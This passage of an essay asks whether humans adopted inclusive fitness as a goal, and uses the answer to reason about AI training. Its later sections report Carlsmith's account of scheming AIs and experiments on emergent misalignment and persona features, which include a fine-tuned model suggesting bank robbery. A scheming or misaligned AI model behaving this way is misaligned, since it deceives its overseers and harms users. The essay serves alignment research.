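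The indirect route is the most convincing of the four because it helps to explain both what people want and what they don't. But it is incomplete, because people also want some things they can never see or smell, such as fame after death. If that wish grew out of a desire to be admired by the people around them, one might ask why love of children did not similarly grow into a passion for distant descendants.

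The poster replied to the critic's list with the four conditions given earlier: people sometimes want the goal, they act on that wish, their actions succeed, and genes can adjust the tendency. The poster maintained that the first condition was not met for inclusive fitness itself. But if people did sometimes want surviving grandchildren, the poster said, they must have failed to act on the wish or to achieve it, and limits on planning and intelligence could be part of the reason. The poster's theory would then fit the evidence but not necessarily explain it better than other theories do. This is a considerable concession, because failing to act or to succeed has little to do with lacking the concept.

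On this evidence, the lack of the concept explains why nobody pursued inclusive fitness as such, but little else. Even with the concept, people would have known too little about cause and effect to use it well, and a strong desire would have been hard to link to it genetically.

This only partly supports the pessimists. The critic thought that limits on planning time would still apply to AI, that path dependence might well apply too, and that limits on intelligence would matter less as systems improved. But training can shape a learned concept more directly than evolution can, because it changes the numbers in a network that directly produce its internal representation of an idea such as honesty. The critic counted one step of indirection, perhaps two for a model that reasons in writing, and more for a system that keeps learning after training. The critic still expected human feedback to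 give AIs a collection of unreliable proxies, though perhaps slightly better ones than evolution gave us.

### How much a genome can specify

*The evolution argument sucks* treats the indirect route as a complete barrier. It claims that genes cannot specify an adult who has a highly abstract goal reliably and in every environment. This may be true as worded, because the test is so strict that many ordinary human abilities would fail it. A child who never encounters language, for example, does not learn to speak. Tooby and Cosmides describe genes and the stable features of an environment as twin inheritances, because an adaptation develops properly only when an animal receives both.

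A fairer question is whether any genome similar to ours would lead most people, raised in ordinary human company, to care strongly about having descendants. The post leaves this open, saying only that it isn't obvious such genomes exist and that we don't know how hard selection was pushing in that direction. The post also claims that most people want a future with many people like themselves, and it counts this as wanting their genes to spread. If that is right, genes and a normal upbringing already produce a fairly abstract wish of this kind, so it is hard to see why a stronger one should be impossible.

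The human genome is small compared with a large language model. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the genome at about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits of information. The total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is repetitive. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, over a thousand times as much as the genome.

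Selection also works slowly. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that it could add only a few bits to the human genome per generation. Gradient descent, by comparison, can adjust every number in a network after each batch of text.

Attaching a wish for grandchildren to an idea that each brain has to learn for itself is harder than fitting the wish into the genome. Genes that influenced such a wish might need very little of the genome's 750 megabytes, so size is probably not what kept it out.

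Yudkowsky and Soares find it worrying that AI training has no such bottleneck. Our ancestors had to seem honest and friendly long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. A small genome had no room for a complete guide to lying, and genes that made people actually care about honesty and friendship were a simpler solution. On this view, the genome's small size helped to make kindness one of our goals, as well as helping to keep fitness from becoming one. A large network has room for a vast number of separate patterns of conversation, so training may never need to produce anything like a real friend.

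This is a conjecture, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that biologists are still guessing about how such traits evolved. A small genome cannot be enough by itself, because lions have one too, and male lions routinely kill other males' cubs.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* accepts that genes could not make fitness an explicit goal but still finds reason to worry. It compares the genome to the code that developers write before training, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training. It imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high inclusive fitness. She has no way to give them that goal, so she gives them a dislike of pain, a taste for sweet food and other drives, and checks that these work well in the Africa of that time. When she returns in 2025, she finds people drinking Coca-Cola, playing video games and taking drugs to suppress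 the hunger she gave them.

The drives Ev gave her creations worked where she tested them. Her creations then invented things she had not foreseen, and the lack of an explicit goal began to matter much more. Developers could end up in her position if they could shape an AI's drives but not its final aims, and the AI kept learning and inventing after training. The review notes that developers can watch their systems, an important difference from Ev, who left hers alone for 100,000 years.

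### Selection on minds that have the concept

Carlsmith suggested a way to remove the missing concept from the comparison in an earlier work, *Scheming AIs* (2023). He imagines that human technology stays at its present level while natural selection continues for a very long time. He then asks which of three kinds of people would eventually be most common:

- people who value inclusive fitness, or something very like it, for its own sake
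- people who value something that goes closely with it, such as having as many children as possible, and never think about fitness itself
- people with other long-term aims who pursue fitness because it will give their values more power in the future

Each kind corresponds to a possible result of AI training. An AI might come to want what its developers intended, the reward itself, or something that merely accompanied high reward. It might also be what Carlsmith calls a schemer, an AI that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later.

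He recognises that the comparison is loose, because selection changes genomes, which build brains, which then learn values, and ideas also spread by teaching. He suggests making it closer to AI training by imagining selection that acts directly on whole human brains, which already contain the concepts needed for all three kinds of goal. The comparison would be closer still if selection had acted on brains from the beginning, so that people might have had quite different values by the time they understood evolution.

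Carlsmith has no firm opinion about who would win. He thinks people today are most like those who value something correlated with fitness, although the things they value, such as pleasure and status, correlate with it rather poorly. He also finds it plausible that groups with a long-term ideology would come to dominate, and observes that many of the groups that have come closest to maximising reproduction seem to have such an ideology.

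If the three kinds of people in the example had equally many descendants, selection would not favour any of them, whatever they were thinking. People devoted to inclusive fitness could become more common than people who just wanted large families only if the two groups often behaved differently. They might treat relatives differently. For example, a woman who cared only about her own children would refuse to give up one of them so that her sister could have three more, even though giving one up would raise her inclusive fitness by half an offspring (3 × 1/2 − 1). But such opportunities are rare, and a woman who was merely very fond of her nieces and nephews would also make that sacrifice.

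The easiest change from present human nature is probably a stronger desire for children, since many people already have a moderate one. Replacing that stronger desire with a concern for gene variants would then add little to fitness.

A similar question arises for AI. Carlsmith takes the possibility of scheming seriously because many different long-term goals could give a model a reason to behave well in training, and one of them might be only a small change away from its existing goals. He also gives two reasons for doubt. Gradient descent works in small steps, and it is not clear that each step towards scheming would raise the model's reward. Earlier training should also have brought the model fairly close to the goal its developers intended, so that goal may be only a small change away too.

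### Selection since 1964

Now that people have the concept, selection could in principle have begun to act on how they respond to it. Sixty-two years passed between Hamilton's main paper and 2026, which is 2.2 generations if a generation lasts 28 years.

The breeder's equation, which plant and animal breeders use to predict the results of selection, gives an idea of how much could have changed:

R = h² × S.

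R is the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is roughly the share of the differences between individuals that parents pass on through their genes. S, the selection differential, is the amount by which the parents' average, weighted by their number of surviving children, exceeds the population's average.

Suppose the trait is how readily a person who understands inclusive fitness would make it a goal, measured in standard deviations. In a typical population, about one person in six is more than one standard deviation above average. If each additional standard deviation brings 10% more surviving children, the selection differential S is 0.1. If the heritability h² is 0.2, the trait's average rises by 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02 standard deviations per generation.

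The values in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured this trait. The last column shows how long it would take to move the average by three standard deviations. The average person would then be as inclined to pursue fitness as only about one person in 740 is at the start.

| Assumptions | Change per generation | Change since 1964 | Time to move by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h² = 0.2, 10% more children, everyone knows the concept | 0.02 | 0.04 | 150 generations, or 4,200 years |
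| The same, but one person in ten knows it | 0.002 | 0.004 | 1,500 generations, or 42,000 years |
| h² = 0.4, 30% more children, everyone knows it | 0.12 | 0.26 | 25 generations, or 700 years |

Under the assumptions in the top row, the change so far would be like a population's average height increasing by about three millimetres. Even this is an overestimate, because the trait cannot affect how many children people have if they have never learned the concept, and most people haven't. The assumptions in the bottom row strongly favour rapid change, but the resulting change is still only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

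The longer forecasts are much less certain. They assume that heritability stays the same, but Symons points out that consistent selection tends to use up the genetic differences it depends on. Progress would slow unless new mutations replaced them. The advantage in number of children might also shrink or reverse as customs changed. However, parents also teach their children, and a community that raises its children to want large families can grow quickly without any genetic change.

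With contraception, the number of children people have depends more on how many they want, so selection may now favour a desire for children more strongly than before. But this would make people want children more, not make them more interested in inclusive fitness. A couple who already want eight children would hardly behave differently if they also cared about spreading their gene variants.

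## Evidence from people who have learned the concept

The reply depends on the factual claim that people who understand inclusive fitness do not make it their goal. These people have far better means of pursuing it than earlier generations had. Moulay Ismael needed an empire to have hundreds of children, but a healthy man can now father children through sperm banks without raising any of them, and a rich man can hire surrogate mothers to carry his children. If biologists had adopted fitness as their goal, we would expect them to use these means.

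### Birth rates

Most parents have never heard of Hamilton's concept of inclusive fitness, so birth rates are not direct evidence about people who know it. But they are evidence of how strongly people pursue a similar goal that everyone understands, having many children.

The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children the average woman would have if current birth rates at each age held throughout her life. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to keep its population steady without immigration. The CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026) gives 3,606,400 births for 2025, or 53.1 for every 1,000 women aged 15 to 44. This rate was nearly 20% lower than two decades earlier, according to *US fertility rate dropped to another record low in 2025* (McPhillips, Wallace and Luhby, 2026). The Greek newspaper To Vima carried a Wall Street Journal calculation that the total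 fertility rate was 1.57. Women over 30 were having more children, which made the fall less steep, as Mann (2026) reported in *U.S. birth rate drops to record low*.

The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world average at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that it had fallen to at most 2.19. Because more children die young in poor countries, they put the worldwide replacement rate at about 2.20, so humanity may have dropped just below it. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports their warning that so small a difference could be measurement error. It also gives their 2025 figures for individual countries, including 0.87 for Thailand, 1.01 for Colombia and 1.51 for Mexico, so very small families are no longer limited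 to rich countries.

Fitness is relative, so a small family can still be keeping up with the population when the national average is low. An American couple with two children, for example, is slightly above the average of 1.57. But many couples with two children could raise four, who would have an excellent chance of growing up. They choose not to, and the reasons they give are mostly money, careers and how much attention each child should have.

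### Donors

Donating sperm or eggs is a purer test, because it produces descendants without the work of raising them. A child conceived from a man's donated sperm adds as much to his fitness as one he supports for twenty years. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that sperm and egg banks pay donors, although a person set on spreading their genes ought to be willing to pay the bank. They add that people compete far harder for promotions and places at elite universities than for chances to donate.

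The payment partly compensates for inconvenience. Sperm banks turn away most applicants, and those they accept have to come in regularly for months. Egg donors need about two weeks of hormone injections and a minor operation. Some people also dislike the idea that a stranger might one day trace them as a parent. These are good reasons for someone with a mild interest in having descendants to stay away, but they would hardly deter someone who cared about descendants more than anything else. Most healthy men have never found out whether a sperm bank would accept them.

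A few men have gone much further. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch musician, Jonathan Meijer, to stop donating sperm to prospective parents. He had fathered at least 550 children and had misled parents about the number. His lawyer said he wanted to help people who could not otherwise have a family. Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, wrote in 2024 that he had more than 100 biological children in twelve countries. He said he first donated as a favour to a friend, and that a clinic then persuaded him that good donors were scarce and that he had a civic duty to continue. A Moscow clinic has since advertised free treatment with his sperm, at his expense. Mitsutoki Shigeta, a wealthy Japanese man, paid surrogate mothers in Thailand and won custody of 13 of the resulting children in 2018. The founder of an agency he had used told reporters that Shigeta wanted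 ten to fifteen babies a year for the rest of his life and had mentioned that they could vote for him in elections.

Some people do spend money to have more genetic children, as Durov and Shigeta did. Their motives are harder to establish, because wanting to help the childless sounds respectable to a court or the public whether or not it is the real reason. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some people who try to spread their genes mainly enjoy beating the competition, and would compete just as eagerly over children without DNA. Having as many children as possible is also close to, but not the same as, maximizing inclusive fitness. Each extra child that a man's brother has counts half as much as one of his own, so a man who really wanted inclusive fitness would also urge his brothers to donate sperm.

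Some fertility doctors have secretly used their own sperm. Donald Cline of Indianapolis did so in the 1970s and 1980s, and DNA tests have since linked him to more than 90 children. He said he had thought he was helping women who badly wanted a baby. Commenters discussed doctors like him under *Deprecated*, an online essay, later withdrawn by its author, which argued that some humans are fitness maximisers. One commenter replied that even these doctors had not tried very hard, since none was known to have bribed colleagues to use only his sperm or to have spent a lifetime's savings on a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Incompetence couldn't excuse the failure to pay for surrogates, the commenter thought, because that would only have required writing a cheque. Another wondered whether such a doctor had entered the profession for this purpose or had noticed an opportunity once there.

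### Hamilton, Price and Fisher

Hamilton understood inclusive fitness before anyone else. He married in 1967 and had three daughters, an ordinary number for a British family of the time. He spent much of his life on fieldwork, some of it dangerous, and died in 2000 after falling ill on an expedition to the Congo to investigate a theory about the origin of HIV.

Hamilton thought his work had practical importance. In *'Morals can not be drawn from facts but guidance may be'*, Swenson (2015) uses his unpublished papers from the 1960s and early 1970s to examine whether he meant his theory only to describe behaviour or also to guide it. She finds that he was deeply worried by the political chaos of the time and hoped science could give people enough self-understanding to build a new social order. Someone could hold this ambition for society without wanting more copies of his own genes.

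George Price, whose equation helped Hamilton revise the theory in 1970, did almost the opposite of maximising his fitness. He had two daughters from a marriage that had ended in the 1950s, and was living alone in London when he worked on evolution. After a religious conversion in 1970, he gave his money and belongings to homeless people and let them stay in his flat. They were strangers whose relatedness to him was about zero, so Hamilton's rule would not have favoured any sacrifice for them. Sending the same money to his daughters would have done more for his inclusive fitness. However, Price was ill and increasingly distressed before he took his own life in 1975, so his conduct can't be treated as typical of people who learn the theory.

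Fisher is the awkward case for the reply because he had eight children partly as a result of his views on evolution. He supported eugenics, a now-discredited movement that hoped to improve the human population by influencing who had children, and he believed that people of high ability like himself should have large families. But his declared aim was to change the make-up of the population, and the weighting of relatives' offspring that he worked out for caterpillars played no obvious part in it. Haldane, who knew as much as Fisher about selection among relatives, had no children.

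These biographies show that expert knowledge of the theory is compatible with almost any kind of family life. They cannot show how common each kind is, and nobody has compiled the family sizes and private aims of the thousands of biologists who have used the theory.

### Are small families a strategy?

One defence of the idea that humans pursue fitness is that having a small family may be a good way to do so. Parents with two children can give each a better education and a larger inheritance than parents with four can. If wealthier children later have more children and pass on the advantage, the two-child family might have more descendants than the four-child family after several generations.

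The mechanism is real, and *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why it should be stronger in modern economies. Children no longer earn part of their keep, fewer relatives live nearby to help, and good jobs require long and expensive schooling, so siblings compete for what their parents can give. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* found a similar effect among the poor in the past, using church registers to follow three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless families, each additional birth brought a smaller gain in fitness, because fewer of the children in large families survived and had families themselves. Landowning families did not have these diminishing returns.

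Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, examined whether having a small family is an advantage in a rich modern society. They started with everyone born alive at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and traced 98% of them through parish archives. After they excluded the few who had emigrated permanently before age 60, 13,672 people remained. They then used national registers to identify all of these people's biological descendants born by the end of 2009, including great-grandchildren and the first great-great-grandchildren.

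The hospital had recorded the occupation of each family's head, and a census gave the number of children for about half of the families. The researchers used these records to study how growing up in a small or a prosperous family affected people's school marks, education and income, and those of their children and grandchildren. They also compared how many descendants each family line produced.

Small families did bring educational and economic success. People from families with one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families with seven or more. They were also much more likely to go to university and had higher incomes. The advantage was greatest where the parents were well off. It shrank from one generation to the next but was still detectable among the grandchildren of the people born in the hospital.

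Small families and high status did not lead to more descendants. After the first generation, they brought no gain in survival, marriage or number of children. The wealthier family lines even had fewer descendants in the latest generation, mainly because people in them started families later and fewer of their great-grandchildren had been born by 2009.

The researchers also calculated a long-term measure of fitness. They estimated how many more children each living descendant would have, given the descendant's age, sex and existing family, multiplied that number by the descendant's relatedness to the ancestor, and added up the results. Suppose a woman's own children are past childbearing, and she has three young grandchildren and four young great-grandchildren who can each expect 1.9 children. Her score is 3 × 1.9 × 1/4 plus 4 × 1.9 × 1/8, or about 2.4.

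This score rose in an almost straight line with the number of children a person had, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. If medium-sized families were best, the score would have fallen above some number of children. The number of children accounted for 71% of the variation in long-term fitness. The people born in the hospital had 1.7 children on average, far below the number that would have given them the most descendants.

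The study supports only limited conclusions. The score leaves out nieces, nephews and cousins, so it measures only part of inclusive fitness, and a childless man who supported his sister's family would score zero. People who have many children may also be healthier or more sociable than others, in which case a couple who copied them might not do quite as well. The study covers only Uppsala, in a country whose generous welfare state keeps poor children alive and in school. Most of the cohort's children were also born before 1964, when Hamilton published his theory. The study tests whether small families increase fitness and provides no evidence about parents who had read Hamilton.

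Later work is mixed, but it does not show that the defence is right. *Life-history tradeoffs in a historical population (1896–1939) undergoing rapid fertility decline* used birth records and found no evidence that mothers who had more children had less healthy ones. By contrast, Robert Lynch's study of Icelandic genealogies, as summarised in a review by Pehlivanoglu (2022), found that people with more siblings lived shorter lives and had fewer children.

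Even if the Icelandic result holds everywhere, small families are not necessarily best. As an invented example, suppose each child in a family of n goes on to have 2 − 0.1n children, so that each additional sibling reduces the number of children the others have.

| Children | Grandchildren through each | Total grandchildren |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 8.4 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
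| 12 | 0.8 | 9.6 |

Each child in the family of ten does much worse than each child in the family of two, but the larger family still has nearly three times as many grandchildren. For two children to be the best number, the damage from each extra child would have to be several times greater.

Researchers have offered various explanations of why people nevertheless have small families, and *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares them. One is that contraception separated sex from reproduction. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan has proposed another, which Goodman and her colleagues find their results support. In his account, for most of the past, wealth and status closely predicted whether a person's children would survive and reproduce, so selection favoured people who sought both and had fewer children when a large family threatened their wealth or status. In a modern economy,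 parents can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects, but almost every child survives however much they spend. People still pursue wealth and status, even though this no longer leads to more surviving descendants.

A parent might still be pursuing fitness but miscalculating how to achieve it. Parents' reactions to the facts should show whether this is so. Someone who had stopped at two children in order to have more descendants would, on learning of the Swedish results, think seriously about having a larger and poorer family. Most parents would find it repugnant to make their children's lives worse in order to have more of them.

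### Paying for a child of one's own

Infertile couples provide the best evidence that people care about genes to some degree. In the United States, one cycle of in vitro fertilisation, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, often costs more than $15,000 and frequently fails. Many couples pay for several cycles before they consider adoption or a donor. In 1992 doctors in Brussels reported the first pregnancies from injecting a single sperm into an egg, which allows men with very few sperm to have genetic children. Many couples who would once have used a donor's sperm now choose this injection instead.

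Some may choose it because they want a child who looks like them or shares their talents, and others because they want to avoid the legal uncertainties of adoption or having a third person involved in the family. The woman can become pregnant with either kind of sperm, so the wish to be pregnant does not explain the choice. Still, the choice strongly suggests that a genetic tie matters to many people in its own right.

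But they want this tie with the one or two children they plan to have, and seldom want more children for the sake of more such ties. Couples commonly stop treatment once their family feels complete, even if they have frozen embryos left. When treatment with their own eggs or sperm fails, many accept a donor's, and then love and support a child who is genetically unrelated to one of them. A parent who wanted only inclusive fitness would see an unrelated child as a waste of money.

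Women who freeze their eggs have similar priorities. A fertility specialist whom McPhillips and her colleagues interviewed said that the largest group of these patients had not found a suitable partner and did not want children alone. They are willing to wait even though they risk having no children at all. A woman who cared only about having descendants and could afford to raise a child could use a sperm bank right away.

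### Refusing the offers

*Deprecated* was as sympathetic to fitness as anything in the debate, but its author still turned down Soares's offer to be killed and replaced by a maximiser of her genes' fitness, calling herself a mediocre optimiser in that regard. She added that if everyone who accepted the offer had even ten offspring, their descendants would soon make up most of humanity. This may be true, but it concerns which people would become common in future, and she had been arguing about people alive now.

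She had better objections to his milder offer, which was to exchange the enjoyment of beauty for calculations about fitness. People might refuse because they distrust anyone who proposes to operate on their brain, or because enjoying beautiful things helps them cope with stress, which is good for fitness. She suggested less frightening versions. One is a pill that makes you crave exactly the foods your body needs. In another, a genie has found you the perfect partner, who will die if exposed to fine art. She expected most people to take the pill and most single people to want to meet the partner.

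People would probably accept these offers, but not for the sake of fitness. One commenter said they would happily take the pill because they were trying to lose weight and wanted a longer and more pleasant life, and that they had not thought about having more children. People also want a perfect partner for its own sake. These offers show that people do not value art above everything. To show that people value fitness, an offer would have to increase their fitness while giving them nothing else they want, and people are much less keen on such offers.

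People may also not know or admit what they want. Somebody who openly cared about nothing but spreading their genes would make an unattractive partner, so selection might have favoured people who sincerely denied it. Interviews and thought experiments could never rule this out. Private behaviour, such as donating to a sperm bank without telling friends, is more informative. If people had a strong hidden desire for fitness, we would expect many men to be eager to donate.

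### Children without DNA

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a treatment that replaces a child's DNA with other molecular machinery to argue that parents who accept it do not care about their genes. According to two replies, this may not follow, because fitness may not be about DNA at all.

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, made one of them under *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, where Soares had asked whether people care that their children have genomes. Turner argued that the term inclusive fitness is not defined well enough to answer the question. Throughout evolution, the information that parents passed on was always written in DNA, so the history of selection fits both selection for copies of the molecule and selection for the information in it, and can't settle which is the true criterion. He regards this as a common problem with training criteria, because a record of what scored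 well usually fits more than one description of the criterion.

*The evolution argument sucks* goes further and says that the criterion was always information. The word gene can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, which Mendel inferred from his peas before anyone knew what it was made of. The post points out that an animal could easily carry several extra copies of its genome in every cell. If selection favored copies of the molecule, animals should do this, but they don't, and human red blood cells even discard their DNA. An animal succeeds in evolution when its traits become more common, whatever material encodes them. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people may care about passing on some of their traits but doubt that they care about genes specifically. The post argues that this distinction makes no sense, because passing on traits is what propagating genes means.

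The point about red blood cells is convincing, and it makes the example depend on a detail that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open, which is whether the new machinery preserves each child's own gene variants. If it copies them into another material and passes them to the next generation in the usual way, grandchildren would take after their grandparents as they do now, and parents who accepted the treatment would have given up nothing that selection ever acted on. If every treated child instead receives the same standard machinery, a child would be no more likely than a stranger's child to pass on the parents' variants. The parents' relatedness to later generations would then fall to zero, even though their own child's personality had not changed.

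Only the second version tests whether parents care about genetic fitness. Some parents who would accept the first version would probably refuse the second, because they would like their grandchildren to resemble the family. Others would accept it to spare a child from cancer. Parents who use donated eggs already accept something similar for one side of the family, so it is reasonable to guess that many would agree.

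Soares accepts that natural selection cannot want one version of fitness over another. Turner asked why he had then brought up genomes. The example does seem unnecessary, because sperm banks spread a donor's traits and his DNA equally well. Most men ignore sperm banks, so people are not trying to maximise the spread of either.

### The case that some people do aim at fitness

*Deprecated* is the fullest statement of the opposite view. Its author said she knew people who made every major decision to have many high-quality children. She said they chose partners for parental ability and apparent genetic health, and gave up careers that would leave no time for a family. She admitted they were a minority, but expected their share to grow now that sex and status no longer reliably produce children.

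She had also felt some of this herself during her first pregnancy, when she began to experience herself as part of an organism that stretched across generations. Her own survival came to seem less important than the bloodline's. This felt so much like caring about inclusive fitness that she could not believe people who said nobody cared about it.

A commenter replied that if the woman had been pursuing inclusive fitness, she would already have cared about the same intergenerational organism before the pregnancy, including her cousins, at about an eighth of the strength. A sudden and powerful concern for one's own child looks much more like maternal love, which evolved because it served fitness but is not a desire for fitness. The commenter also defined maximising more strictly, as an endless, inventive search for new ways to increase a quantity. Parents do worry about dangers to their children,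 but hardly anyone keeps inventing new ways to multiply copies of their genes.

The author came to agree with this view and marked the essay as deprecated, but kept it online because she thought it good practice not to delete history. She explained that she had been using "optimiser" in its everyday sense, in which a student who studies almost all the time but sees a partner once a week is still optimising for grades.

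She withdrew the claim that anyone maximises fitness in the strict sense, but nothing in the exchange disproved her report that some people organise their lives around having children. A person can want descendants very much without wanting them above all else. Her essay is therefore still some evidence that a concept close to inclusive fitness can be a powerful explicit goal for a minority, although it describes people she knew personally and nobody has measured how many there are.

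Alex Flint, another commenter on Soares's post, noticed that people who believe they are maximising something can also become more like maximisers of it. Young adults who wrongly think money is what they ultimately value may act increasingly as if it were over the course of their lives. A person who learned about inclusive fitness and decided it was their real purpose might change in the same way. Flint thought nobody gets close to completing the change.

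### How far the evidence reaches

Measuring the effect of learning the concept would require two similar groups of people, only one of which had learned it, and nobody has made this comparison. Comparing biologists with the general public would be misleading, because biologists spend longer in education, and people who do so tend to have fewer children whatever they study. A better study might follow students admitted to a course on social evolution and equally qualified applicants who just missed a place, then, decades later, count their children and their applications to donate sperm or eggs.

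Without such a comparison, we can't exclude a small effect. Learning the theory may lead one person in a thousand to have another child, or make some readers a little more generous to their nephews. We can more confidently exclude a very large effect. Thousands of researchers have used Hamilton's work closely enough to cite it. If even one in a hundred had adopted inclusive fitness as an overriding goal, dozens of biologists should have extraordinary numbers of children, and some of them would probably have been noticed. A few might have donated sperm in secret, but DNA tests now expose many such secrets, as they did for Cline.

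Few people outside biology have seriously considered whether to adopt inclusive fitness as a goal. Many who have heard of it think of it as an explanation of bees and ants, and have never asked whether to adopt it themselves. Their indifference is weaker evidence than the indifference of a specialist who has thought the matter through.

All of these people, including the specialists, learned the concept after most of their desires had formed. Schools could teach relatedness to six-year-olds to see whether it changes what they want as adults, but this would test only the effects of learning within one lifetime.

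## Evidence from AI systems that understand a goal before training

Reinforcement learning on a language model is similar to raising thousands of generations of people who understand inclusive fitness, an experiment nobody can run. The model already has a working grasp of honesty, kindness and cheating when this training begins. If humans ignore inclusive fitness because they lacked the concept while they evolved, as the objection holds, this training should be much better than natural selection at turning its target into a goal. Whether that would be good depends on what one takes the target to be.

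### Two counterparts of fitness

Inclusive fitness could correspond either to the reward or to the value developers have in mind when they design it, such as honesty. Natural selection has no designer with a value in mind, so the comparison with evolution does not settle which one inclusive fitness corresponds to.

Selective breeding differs from natural selection because breeders intend a result. One critic of Yudkowsky and Soares argues that training an AI is more like dog breeding than natural selection. Breeders choose the conditions their animals live in and the behaviour they breed for, much as developers choose the training text and the rewards. The critic thinks it is misleading to judge dogs by whether they pursue inclusive fitness, since breeders wanted animals that get on with people. Judged by what breeders wanted, dogs turned out fairly well. They have lower resting levels of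 the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked.

Suppose a breeder lets only gentle dogs reproduce. A dog that understood this rule and wanted puppies above all else would be gentle whenever the breeder was watching. The breeder wants a dog that is simply gentle, and such a dog would ignore the selection criterion, just as humans ignore inclusive genetic fitness.

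| What the model pursues | Has it adopted the reward as its goal? | Has it adopted the intended value? |
|---|---|---|
| High scores by any means | Yes | No |
| Honesty, as developers mean it | No | Yes |
| Something that only resembles honesty | No | No |

Developers hope for the outcome in the middle row. But if fitness corresponds to reward, that outcome is an example of the failure that pessimists point to in humans. So a model that ignores reward may have turned out very well or rather badly, depending on what it pursues instead.

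The critic admits that the example of dogs is only mildly reassuring. A superintelligent dog might replace its owners with kinder ones who played with it all day. Breeders also have to wait for useful mutations and, like natural selection, cannot directly attach a desire to a learned idea. Someone who preferred the comparison with evolution replied that breeding leaves out the pessimists' main worry. Humans, unlike dogs, went from having few ways to satisfy their desires to having a vast number.

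### Strengthening a concept the model already has

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models that behaved well, training them a little further on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that each contained a security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. One advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, according to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog post about this and later experiments. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when models were trained on secure code, or on insecure code in an educational setting.

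Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It may happen because the pretraining text contains many villains and cheats, so the network has already learned how such characters talk. Making its answers a little more like theirs is an easy way to make insecure code more likely, and it also brings out the characters' other traits.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI examined this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any one set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

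Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They supplied only a grader that gave high scores to incorrect answers, with no examples of bad answers. The model still became misaligned in many of the fields, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned playing a "bad boy" character. Because a score contains far less information than a set of written answers, they suggest that this kind of misalignment must be easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

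To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate patterns called features. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after the harmful training and picked the thousand, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active. They turned each of these up or down to see how the answers changed. In ordinary text, the most influential feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned versions behave better.

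Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found much the same in four open-weight models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). After training on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, the models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of a set of open-ended questions. After training on good answers in the same fields, the share was below 0.5%. In one model, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time without any harmful training. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never had this effect.

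These models, then, have something like the "knob" that the human genome lacked. Training on scores alone made a concept the model had already learned govern its behaviour. This supports the objection, and also Carlsmith's view that concepts acquired early are more likely to shape motives. But the graders in these experiments rewarded bad advice on particular subjects, and the models acquired a bad character, which nobody had aimed for.

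Vetter and colleagues also found that the concept alone is not enough to make a model misaligned. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably make the models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

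Training a model to behave well in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. Wang and colleagues trained the GPT-4o model that had learned to write insecure code on 120 examples of secure code, which removed almost all of its misalignment. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. In a later project, OpenAI researchers added a small amount of reinforcement learning for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for people's well-being. The resulting model improved on 44 of 53 tests for problems such as deception and flattery, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health.

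*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that some people who worry about AI, including Yudkowsky, speculated that emergent misalignment might be very good news. Developers can never give examples of every good act, but they do not have to if a few examples are enough to strengthen a model's general idea of goodness. The post adds that a character that changes so easily could also change back.

### The same answers can teach different lessons

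The poster who compared human evolution with reinforcement learning from human feedback argued that training strengthens whatever caused an answer. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) came close to testing this in *Inoculation Prompting*, because they kept the answers the same and changed only the apparent reason for them.

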